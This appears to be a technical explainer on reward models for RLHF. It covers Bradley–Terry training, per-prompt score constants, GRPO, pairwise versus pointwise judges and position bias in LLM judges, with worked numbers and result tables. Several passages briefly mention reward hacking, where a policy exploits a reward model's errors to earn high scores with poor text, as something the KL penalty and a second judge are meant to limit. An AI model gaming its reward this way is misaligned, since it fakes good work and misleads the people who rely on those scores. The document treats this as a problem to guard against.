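# Reward models that compare two responses and reward models that score one

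## How reward models are trained and used

A reward model judges a language model's responses so that training can make the better ones more likely. Developers need one because most requests to a language model don't have answers that a program can check. A program can check a sum or run code against its tests, but not tell whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. People can judge tone, but not at the speed and volume that training requires. So developers collect a limited number of human judgments, train a reward model on them, and then use the reward model's judgments instead.

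The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. That version remains the template, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook Lambert was still revising in September 2026, sets out the same three steps.

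### The three steps

The first step produces a language model that can follow instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned its model GPT-3 on example answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts.

In the second step, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in this dataset gave OpenAI hundreds of thousands of comparisons. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason for collecting rankings instead of scores, which is that labelers often find it hard to score a response directly. OpenAI then trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters to predict which response in a pair the labelers had preferred.

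Those preferences are noisy. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on the preferences of the rest. The models predicted the choice correctly 69.6% of the time, nearly as often as the contractors agreed with one another.

The third step trains the policy, which is the standard name for the language model under training. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response (one response sampled in this way is a rollout). The reward model returns a number for it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Nobody labels anything at this stage. OpenAI used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, and subtracted a penalty from the score:

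reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the model from the first step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is called the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text in the comparisons the reward model was trained on. A policy that moves too far from that text can exploit the reward model's errors and produce incoherent text that scores well.

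In 73.4% of comparisons, labelers preferred OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained with the full procedure, to a 175-billion-parameter model trained with only the first step.

### From a comparison to a score

A comparison is not a score, and getting from one to the other takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players:

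P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ as a response to x. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the more y₁'s score exceeds y₂'s, the closer the probability is to 1.

Training looks for the weights that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which y_w won and y_l lost, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

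loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model puts the chance that a person prefers A at 73%. If the labeler chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. The magnitude of the loss's slope with respect to the gap is one minus the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice, which is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. Choosing B, the less expected response, therefore leads to a larger correction to the scores.

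Suppose many people judge this pair and 73 in 100 choose A. The two forces balance when the gap reaches log(73/27), or about 1. The gap is the log odds that a person picks A, so it measures how predictable the choice is, which can differ from how much better A is. If B is a copy of A with one obvious typo, almost everybody will choose A and the gap will be large, though A is only slightly better. Two very different poems may divide readers evenly and get equal scores.

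### The constant that the comparisons leave open

Only the gap between two scores appears in the formula and in the loss. Add 10 to both responses in the example, so that A has 11.5 and B has 10.5. The gap is still 1, the probability is still 73%, and the loss has not moved. The general statement takes one line. Let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt and not on the response, and define new scores r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

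r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

People always compare responses to the same prompt, so c(x) cancels out of every comparison, and more data of this kind would not determine it. A trained network still settles on some constant for each prompt, but the comparisons don't correct it. A response that scores 4 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another, and Wu and colleagues advise against comparing scores across prompts for this reason. OpenAI shifted its reward model so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero, but it applied the same shift to every prompt, so the differences between prompts remained.

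In principle, the constant need not do any harm. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training from preferences without a separate reward model, shows that two reward functions which differ only by such a constant have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. The constant changes the reward of every possible response to a prompt by the same amount, so it gives none of them an advantage.

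Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, but it may affect training along the way. PPO updates the policy using an advantage, which is the score minus a value network's learned estimate of what the policy usually gets on that prompt. If the estimate is 1.0 and a rollout scores 1.5, the advantage is 0.5. If every score for the prompt then rises by 10, the same rollout's advantage jumps to 10.5 and stays too high until the value network adjusts. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO can make different updates under two equivalent reward functions if the value network has the same initialization in both cases. OpenAI instead initialized its value network from the reward model, which presumably carried over much of the constant.

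Wu and colleagues also built an algorithm that uses only score differences, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't affect it. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred its responses to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons. But the algorithm also differs from PPO in other ways, such as updating on whole responses rather than token by token, so we can't attribute this result to removing the constant's effect.

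### GRPO's advantage, and best-of-n

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, drops the value network. The DeepSeek paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of PPO that needs less memory, and a year and a half later *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) described it as the workhorse of training for reasoning. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G rollouts and each gets a score, r₁ to r_G. The advantage of rollout i is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

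A_i = ( r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The update then makes every token in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It uses PPO's cap on how far a single update can go.

If four rollouts score 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, their mean is 1.0 and their deviations from it are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses the common form of the standard deviation, which divides by the size of the group. The average squared deviation is 1.25, so the standard deviation is its square root, about 1.12. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

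Adding 10 to all four scores raises the mean to 11.0 but doesn't change the deviations from the mean, so the standard deviation stays the same too. In symbols, (r_i + c) − (mean + c) = r_i − mean. Subtracting the mean therefore cancels the per-prompt constant without needing a value network to track it.

GRPO also cancels the scale of the scores, which is less clearly desirable. Dividing the four scores by 100 leaves the advantages unchanged, but the Bradley–Terry formula does fix the scale. With the original scores, the best rollout would beat the worst in about 95% of comparisons; after the division, it would do so in about 51%. GRPO pushes the policy equally hard in both cases, apart from the effect of a small constant that implementations add to keep the standard deviation away from zero. A group of near-ties, where the order of the scores may be mostly noise, therefore counts as much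 as a group with a clear winner.

GRPO needs one number per rollout, which can come from any source. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer and returns 1 or 0. If one rollout in four is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

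A reward model can also be used without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model ranks first. Only the order of the responses to the same prompt matters, so the constant makes no difference here either.

### Labels, inputs and outputs

The phrase "pairwise reward model" causes much confusion because it does not specify which of three design choices it refers to. The training labels may be comparisons between responses or separate verdicts on single responses. The model may read one response at a time or two together. Its output may be a number or text.

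InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons but scores one response at a time, which is the standard design. In Lambert's code, the network runs once on the prompt with the chosen response, and a small linear layer at the end turns its internal state at the last token into a score. The same network then runs separately on the prompt with the rejected response, and the loss subtracts one score from the other. The network never processes both responses together, and after training it needs only one. Lambert's code correctly calls this a pairwise loss, but the model is pointwise because it computes r(x, y) from a prompt and a single response. A pairwise preference model takes both responses in one input and returns a preference between them.

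Reward models that take a single solution as input and output numbers can be trained on different kinds of labels. Lambert describes an outcome reward model as one that predicts whether a solution will turn out correct, and each solution in its training data is individually labeled correct or incorrect. Some researchers have instead trained on pairs, each containing a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. Lambert rightly counts the result as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, since its loss compares the two solutions.

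Reward models also differ in the form of their output. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, distinguish scalar models, which output a number, generative models, which write a critique that contains the verdict, and semi-scalar models, which do both. Their model, DeepSeek-GRM, writes the principles it will apply, then a critique, and then scores from 1 to 10 that a program extracts from the text. A scalar model returns the same number every time it scores the same response, but a generative model can write a different critique each time, so Liu and colleagues sample DeepSeek-GRM repeatedly and add up the scores.

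| Model | Training labels | Responses read at once | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's reward model | Comparisons, from rankings | One | Number |
| Outcome reward model | Correct or incorrect, for each response | One | Number |
| Bradley–Terry model for correctness | Pairs of one correct and one incorrect response | One | Number |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Preference data and ratings of single responses | One or several | Text with a score for each response |
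| General-purpose language model, asked which of two responses is better | None for this purpose | Two | Text |

Published classifications tend to cover two of the three choices. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) sorts reward models by formulation (numeric or generative) and by scoring scheme, and Liu and colleagues do much the same. Neither classification covers the labels. The meaning of "pointwise" also varies. Liu and colleagues apply it to any model that gives each response its own score, so they count DeepSeek-GRM as pointwise even when it reads several responses together. Under a stricter definition, a model is pointwise only if it reads one response at a time. The difference matters because when a model reads several responses together, the score it gives one can depend on the others.

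## Scoring one response versus judging two together

Where a pointwise reward model gives one response a score r(x, y), a pairwise preference model computes s(x, y, y′), a single number for two responses taken together. The logistic function turns that number into a probability:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( s(x, y, y′) )

The number s is the log-odds that y is the better response, log( P / (1 − P) ), so 0.85 corresponds to a 70% chance and −0.85 to a 30% chance.

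Both kinds of model can learn from the same comparisons. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's social chatbots, train a pointwise model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and a pairwise model with this one:

pairwise loss = −[ t · log σ( s(x, y₀, y₁) ) + (1 − t) · log( 1 − σ( s(x, y₀, y₁) ) ) ]

Here t is 1 if the labeler preferred y₀ and 0 if the labeler preferred y₁, so one of the two terms in the pairwise loss is always zero. The other term is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice, as in the pointwise loss. Nie and colleagues randomly put the preferred response first or second. If it always came first, the model could reach a low loss by always picking the first response.

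A language model can also compute s without a new output layer. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, from ByteDance, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether one response is better than another. The network gives every candidate token a raw score, called a logit, and s is approximately the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". This is less useful if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict by then. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, report that the probabilities of the verdict token often collapse, which makes them poor measures of how close the comparison was. Developers can instead run the judge several times and use the share of verdicts for y, so seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7.

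### What a joint input changes inside the model

Language models use a mechanism called attention, which lets the computation for one token draw on other tokens in the same input. Suppose a user asks how to take a medicine, and two responses give much the same advice, except that one says to take it with food and the other says to take it on an empty stomach. If both responses are in the input, the network can use attention to compare the two instructions and base its verdict on that disagreement.

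A pointwise model has to reduce each response to a number before the two are compared, and that number covers the instruction about food along with the tone, the length and everything else in the response. If the model can't reliably judge the medical question, a small difference in wording may change the scores more than the contradiction does. A pairwise model can locate the disagreement, but seeing both responses together doesn't supply the missing knowledge of pharmacology, so it can still pick the wrong response.

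Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, argued for joint input on these grounds. They wanted to pick the best of several language models' responses to each prompt, and good models' responses often differ only slightly. Short responses may differ by a few words and yet differ greatly in helpfulness or harm. Their model, PairRanker, joins the prompt and two responses into one sequence and computes a score for each response. The preference is the difference between the two scores:

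s(x, y, y′) = a(x, y; y′) − a(x, y′; y)

A model can subtract two scores, as Bradley–Terry does, without being a pointwise model. Here, a(x, y; y′) is the score of y when y′ is the other response in the input, so response A can get one score beside B and a different score beside C.

### When a pairwise model is a pointwise model in disguise

A pairwise model may read both responses and still compute nothing that separate scores couldn't express. The logistic function always rises, so two of its outputs are equal only when its inputs are equal. A pairwise model therefore gives the same probabilities as a Bradley–Terry model exactly when some function r satisfies

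s(x, y, y′) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′) for every pair of responses.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove an equivalent condition, that the odds of y beating y′ must equal h(x, y) / h(x, y′) for some positive function h. Taking logarithms and setting r = log h gives the condition above.

One can also test for this without knowing r. If scores exist, the log-odds along a chain of responses must add up, because B's score cancels:

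s(x, A, B) + s(x, B, C) = r(x, A) − r(x, B) + r(x, B) − r(x, C) = s(x, A, C)

Conversely, if the log-odds add up for every three responses, they can be written as differences between scores. The score can be r(x, y) = s(x, y, y₀), where y₀ is any fixed response. Additivity gives s(x, y, y′) = s(x, y, y₀) + s(x, y₀, y′). It also makes s change sign when its two responses are swapped, so the right-hand side equals r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Changing y₀ adds the same constant to every score for the prompt, and comparisons don't determine that constant.

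Additivity is a strong restriction. Sixteen responses to one prompt form 120 pairs. A pairwise model whose verdicts don't depend on the order of the responses can set the log-odds for all 120 pairs independently, whereas 16 scores have only 15 independent differences.

If three responses have P(A ≻ B) = 0.7 and P(B ≻ C) = 0.7, each preference has odds of 7 to 3, or log-odds of 0.847. Under Bradley–Terry these log-odds add, so the log-odds of A over C must be 1.695, which makes P(A ≻ C) = 0.845. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the general formula, which here is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09). A pairwise model can output a different value for P(A ≻ C). An output of 0.60 would keep the order A, B, C, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores could reproduce all three probabilities. An output of 0.30 would mean that C beats A,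 so the three preferences would form a cycle.

| Case | P(A ≻ B) | P(B ≻ C) | P(A ≻ C) | Do scores exist that reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.845 | Yes |
| Pairwise model, ordered | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | No |
| Pairwise model, cyclic | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | No |
| Bradley–Terry model fitted to the ordered case | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Yes |

The last row shows the result of fitting scores anyway when people's real preferences are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60 and the dataset contains each pair equally often. The best fit spaces the scores about 0.42 apart. People's preferences were closest to even between A and C, but the fitted scores make that pair the most one-sided. For the cyclic case, the best fit gives all three responses the same score.

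The fit also depends on which pairs the labelers compared, so the same preferences can lead to different reward models. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss finds the scores whose probabilities are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If labelers compared A with B and B with C but never A with C, the scores could match both observed pairs perfectly and still imply a probability of 0.845 that people prefer A to C, when people would have split 60 to 40.

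The additivity assumption is useful where it holds, because two comparisons then determine a third that nobody labeled. A pairwise model has to predict the third from the text of the responses. But when preferences are very strong, inference from two comparisons is sensitive to small differences in the learned probabilities. In an example from Xu and Kankanhalli, B beats C with probability 0.02, and the learned probability that A beats B is 0.9801 in one training run and 0.9999 in another. The implied probability that A beats C is 0.50 in the first run and 0.995 in the second (the paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995).

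Whether a pairwise model departs from additivity depends partly on its training data. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) points out that if the choices come from a Bradley–Terry model, a two-input function fitted to them ideally learns only the difference r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Developers can create such data by drawing each winner from a strong language model and each loser independently from a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these comparisons fit Bradley–Terry exactly, and that a suitable score is the logarithm of the strong model's probability of writing the response divided by the weak model's. A pairwise model might learn the score difference from fewer examples, but with unlimited data it would end up with the same probabilities as a pointwise model. Both would be learning to tell which language model wrote a response, which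 is only a proxy for quality.

Some models read each response separately but can still represent cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, because they give each response several numbers instead of one.

### From ranking models to generative judges

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (May 2023) made an early direct comparison of the two designs in *SLiC-HF*, a Google paper on training models to summarize. They trained two copies of T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on 64,000 human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. For the pointwise copy, they split each comparison into one summary labeled "Good" and one labeled "Bad", and used the probability of "Good" as the score. The pairwise copy, which they called a ranking model, read both summaries and answered "A" or "B". The pairwise copy matched the human choice 73.23% of the time, compared with 71.34%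 for the pointwise copy.

The pointwise copy was not a standard Bradley–Terry model, though. Its labels leave out which summary each one was compared with, so a decent summary that lost to an excellent one is labeled "Bad". Some of the two-point gap may come from that missing information rather than from reading one summary at a time.

Zhao and colleagues then used each model to pick winners and losers among a smaller model's own summaries, and trained the smaller model on those pairs. Human raters preferred the summarizer trained on the pairwise model's picks to an earlier summarizer trained with PPO in 66% of comparisons. They preferred the one trained on the pointwise model's picks to the PPO summarizer in 56%, which was not statistically significant. The raters didn't compare the two new summarizers with each other, so the ten-point difference is only indirect evidence for the pairwise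 model.

*LLM-Blender* followed a month later with PairRanker, which learned from automatic labels in which the winner was the response that more closely resembled a reference answer. With ChatGPT as the judge, PairRanker's picks had a better average rank than those of three rankers that scored responses individually. Those rankers used different training objectives or no training, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of joint input either.

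In November 2023 the same group released PairRM. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2024) write in *llm-blender 0.0.2* that it agrees with human preferences nearly as well as GPT-4, with only 0.4 billion parameters. The model's Hugging Face page, llm-blender's *PairRM-hf*, lists six preference datasets, including conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries.

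Generative pairwise judges date back at least to SLiC-HF, whose ranking model output its choice as text. Reasoning before the choice came later. Wang and colleagues describe judges that analyze each response in writing and then name the better one, and Xu and colleagues describe using votes to smooth out variation between pieces of reasoning. Wang and colleagues contrast these generative models with "discriminative" ones, but their discriminative model reads one response while their generative model reads two, so an experiment that compares them changes both the input and the output.

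### A production system that trains both

Meta's social chatbots let users create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of the model behind these chatbots, and trained a pointwise and a pairwise reward model to predict which response human annotators would find more engaging. Both reward models started from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model with 70 billion parameters, and learned from Meta's pooled preference data.

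Scores from the pointwise model guide reinforcement learning. To evaluate a new version of the chatbot, Meta uses both models to compare its responses with the previous version's, and gets a win rate from each model. Nie and colleagues say the two designs provide complementary signals, and that evaluating with both helps limit reward hacking (high scores earned by exploiting a reward model's errors) and makes the choice of version more robust.

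The logic is sound, since a policy trained against the pointwise model will learn to exploit that model's errors, and a judge with different errors can expose them. But the two models share initial weights and a source of preferences, so they probably share many errors. The report's main example of overfitting doesn't test the idea, because the warning sign was a difference between two sources of traffic, not between a pointwise and a pairwise model. In version 12, the reward-model win rate rose to 70.7% on user traffic and fell to 43.7% on internal traffic, while a measure of how deeply users engaged dropped by 2.9%.

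Nie and colleagues don't explain why they chose the pointwise model for reinforcement learning, but convenience seems a likelier reason than accuracy. In a separate experiment, the pairwise model was 1.5 to 2 percentage points more accurate on comparisons where three annotators agreed. Meta moved from online DPO, which trains on pairs of new responses from the policy, to a variant of GRPO, and the change raised a measure of how regularly users engage by 1.52%. Nie and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's use of the reward scores from all the generated responses. A pointwise model produces those scores directly, while pairwise verdicts would first have to be converted into one number per response.

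The pointwise scores did bias the results when Meta used them to find difficult prompts. A common method is to select the prompts where the policy's average score is lowest, but longer conversations received systematically lower scores whatever their difficulty. Selecting by average score made role-play and romantic prompts four times as common as they should have been. This bias in a deployed system came from the per-prompt constant that training leaves undetermined. Nie and colleagues now select prompts where the scores of different responses vary most, a measure that the constant doesn't affect.

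## Whether the verdict survives swapping the two responses

A pairwise model has to read its two responses in some order, and the order ought not to matter. From here on, the response named first is the one the model reads first. P(A ≻ B) is the probability that the model gives to A when A comes first, and P(B ≻ A) is the probability that it gives to B when B comes first. The model is swap consistent on this pair if

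P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ A) = 1

If the first-place response's win probabilities in the two orders sum to more than 1, each response does better in first place than in second. If they sum to less than 1, each does better in second place. Both are position bias. Swap consistency means that s(x, A, B) = −s(x, B, A), where s is the log-odds that the response listed first wins on prompt x.

A pointwise model always gives the same verdict when the two responses are swapped. It computes r(x, A) and r(x, B) from inputs that contain only one response each, so neither score can depend on the order. Swapping the responses only changes the sign of the difference z between the scores, and σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 for every z.

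Swapping the responses gives a pairwise model a different sequence of tokens, and its outputs for the two orders need not add up to 1. In most current language models, each token can also draw only on earlier tokens, so the model can use the first response when processing the second, but not the reverse.

### One pair in two orders

Suppose A wins with probability 0.70 when A comes first, and B wins with probability 0.45 when B comes first. These sum to 1.15, but they would sum to 1 if order had no effect. With B first, A wins with probability 0.55, so coming first raises A's probability by 15 percentage points. A's average probability over the two orders is 0.625.

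A judge that always names the likelier winner would pick A in both orders, so its verdict wouldn't flip even though its probabilities are biased. A judge that samples its verdicts would often contradict itself:

| Result of one call in each order | Probability |
|---|---|
| A wins both | 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385 |
| B wins both | 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 |
| The response in first place wins both | 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.315 |
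| The response in second place wins both | 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165 |

The verdict flips 48% of the time when the responses are swapped, but mostly because of randomness. An unbiased judge that gave A a probability of 0.625 in both orders would flip 46.9% of the time. The direction of the flips shows the bias more clearly. The response shown first wins both calls 15 percentage points more often than the response shown second. This gap always equals the sum of the probabilities that the first response shown wins in each order, minus 1.

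Randomness alone can't make the verdict flip more than half the time when the two responses are swapped. If response A wins with the same probability p in both orders and the two calls are independent, the verdict flips with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) use this limit in *Who Judges Matters* to interpret 9,312 judgments by four families of open models. The verdict flipped on 55.4% of pairs, so the order must have had a systematic effect.

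### How often judges flip

How often the verdict survives swapping the two responses varies widely between studies. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers. *Matter to Mechanism* (2026) used two Gemini models to compare AI systems on problems in materials research. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, tested newer models under two conditions, so its figures are ranges.

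| Judge | Verdicts that changed after a swap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 78.8% | Awuni and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.2% | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.4% | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25.3% | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 23.6% | *Matter to Mechanism* |
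| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.8–32.1% | *LLMAdBench* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.5–28.4% | *LLMAdBench* |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.2–27.8% | *LLMAdBench* |

These figures don't give a fair ranking of the judges, because the tasks differ. *LLMAdBench* also allows ties and counts a win that turns into a tie as a change. Even so, stronger models' verdicts still sometimes change when the responses are swapped. GPT-5.4's rate also varied by criterion, from 12.7% to 51.6% in one of the two conditions.

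The same judge can favor the first response on one task and the second on another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favored the first response on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries and found a strong preference for the second. Of the 329 comparisons it classed as biased, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 273, and whichever came first in 27. A developer therefore can't use a judge's measured bias on one task to correct its verdicts on another.

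Even on a single task, biases in opposite directions can cancel in the average. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini showed no significant preference for either position overall, but it showed significant position bias on 24 of the 29 questions.

Swapping the two responses is less likely to change the overall winner of many comparisons than to change a single verdict. *AgentLens* (2026) compared two pairs of coding agents in both orders, and the swap did not change the direction of any of its five aggregate metrics. This is more reassuring for leaderboards than for reinforcement learning, which uses individual verdicts as rewards.

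### Training the judge to ignore the order

The remedy that takes the least compute is to randomize the order of the responses in the training data, as Meta did for its chatbots' pairwise reward model. This adds no judge calls, but if each pair appears in only one order, the loss never compares the model's verdicts for the two orders, so they can still conflict.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested stronger training methods in *J1*, a set of judges from Meta that reason in writing before they give a verdict. They trained the judges with GRPO on 22,000 synthetic preference pairs, starting from Llama models. They trained one pairwise version with 8 billion parameters on each pair in a single random order, and another on both orders. A third earned a reward only if it picked the right response in both orders.

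They also trained pointwise judges on the same pairs. These judges score each response on its own, from 0 to 10, and are rewarded if the better response gets the higher score.

The main measure is position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs on which a judge picks the right response in both orders. The table gives results on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of about 12,700 response pairs with checkable answers. Swapping the responses doesn't change a pointwise judge's verdict, but the judge can give both responses the same score, so the last column counts ties for pointwise judges.

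| Judge | Accuracy in each order | Position-consistent accuracy | Flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise, before training | 54.7% and 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| J1 8B, pairwise, random order | 58.3% and 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| J1 8B, pairwise, both orders | 59.2% and 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| J1 8B, pairwise, consistency reward | 58.4% and 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| J1 70B, pairwise, both orders | 72.9% and 72.3% | 61.2% | 21.9% |
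| J1 8B, pointwise | – | 53.8% | 9.4% |
| J1 70B, pointwise | – | 65.0% | 13.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B was about equally accurate in both orders, yet it changed its verdict on 44.1% of pairs when the responses swapped places. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) explains that a judge that flips on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so flips needn't lower its accuracy. A benchmark that shows each pair once, in random order, can therefore miss the problem.

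Training on both orders instead of one barely changed the flip rate on PPE Correctness. It helped more on JudgeBench, a smaller and harder benchmark, where the flip rate fell from 32.9% to 27.7%.

The consistency reward had a clearer effect, but it made the judge more consistent without improving its accuracy within each order. Compared with training on both orders, it cut flips by 8.1 percentage points. The share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the share it got wrong in both rose by 3.3.

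Whitehouse and colleagues found that pointwise J1 beats pairwise J1 on position-consistent accuracy, but this measure puts pairwise judges at a disadvantage. A pairwise judge that guessed independently in each order would be right both times on 25% of pairs, while a pointwise judge that gave random scores would be right on nearly 50%.

A fairer comparison counts a flip or a tie as half right. The pairwise 8B judge with the consistency reward then scores 58.3%, and the pointwise 8B judge scores 58.5%. The pairwise 70B judge scores 72.2%, and the pointwise one scores 71.9%. On this benchmark, the two designs pick the better response about equally often. They differ mainly on the pairs they can't reliably rank, where the pairwise judge's answer often depends on the order of the responses.

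A low flip rate isn't evidence of good judgment, because a judge that always picked the longer response would almost never change its verdict when the two were swapped. EvalPlanner, an earlier 8B judge trained on the same data, flipped on only 25.7% of pairs, but it was right in both orders on only 37.3%.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, also teach a judge to prefer judgments that don't change with the order, length or format of the responses. They then reward it when its pointwise scores and pairwise verdicts agree. Agreement between the two rose from 60.6% in the starting model to 65.5%, so the finished judge's scores and verdicts still disagreed in about a third of cases.

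Training methods like these increase the resources needed to build the judge, but they let developers use a single call per comparison afterwards. J1's results suggest that a single call is still risky, since even the 70B pairwise judge changed its verdict on more than a fifth of pairs when the responses were swapped.

### Averaging the two orders

A developer can instead query the judge in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of judge calls. The average is swap consistent for any judge because it weights both orders equally. In the example, A gets 0.625 and B gets 0.375.

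*The Format is the Filter* (2026) shows what the average removes. Its judges compare a candidate with a reference response on a scale from +2, meaning that the response in first place is much better, to −2, meaning that the one in second place is. It treats each verdict as the sum of a preference for the candidate, q, and a bias towards first place, b. The preference changes sign when the candidate moves to second place, and the bias does not:

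verdict with the candidate first = q + b

verdict with the candidate second = −q + b

Half the difference between the two verdicts is q, the judge's preference for the candidate, and half their sum is b, its bias toward the first response. If the verdict is +2 with the candidate first and +1 with the candidate second, then q is 0.5 and b is 1.5. The judge picked the first response both times, but more strongly when it was the candidate.

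The method is less accurate near the ends of the scale. If q is 2 and b is 1, the verdicts should be +3 and −1, but the judge can't go above +2. The formulas then give a preference of 1.5 and a bias of 0.5, both too small.

Averaging the verdicts from both orders removes the bias from the expected result, but any one comparison is still noisy. In the example, a developer who has only one verdict from each order gets a score of 1, ½ or 0 for A. The mean score is 0.625, with a standard deviation of about 0.34, and B wins both calls 13.5% of the time. More calls in both orders would reduce this noise. A hundred calls with A first would also reduce it, but their average would settle near 0.70 instead of 0.625.

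Setting the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses the most likely next token, doesn't eliminate the noise. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on the Arena-Hard benchmark still flipped at a rate of 4.9%. In a smaller test comparing two models of clearly different quality, one judge's flip rate between runs was 2.86% with the responses in one order and 2.89% in the other. This noise therefore seems largely separate from position bias.

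A judge can give nearly the same verdicts when rerun and still be strongly biased toward one position. Ayyagari found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts when rerun. On the summaries in *BayesJudge*, the same model had 908 biased comparisons. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and in only one did it choose whichever came first. Rerunning the comparisons in the same order wouldn't have exposed that bias.

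Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, used language models to grade exam answers and translations, and compared the grades with experts' scores. Averaging over both orders raised the overall correlation from 0.441 to 0.475, with improvements in seven of nine settings. They didn't compare this with two calls in the same order, so some of the gain may come from having twice as many judgments.

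Averaging also leaves in place any bias that doesn't depend on order. After Awuni and colleagues averaged over both orders, judges still gave responses from their own model family 6.7 percentage points more support than those from other families.

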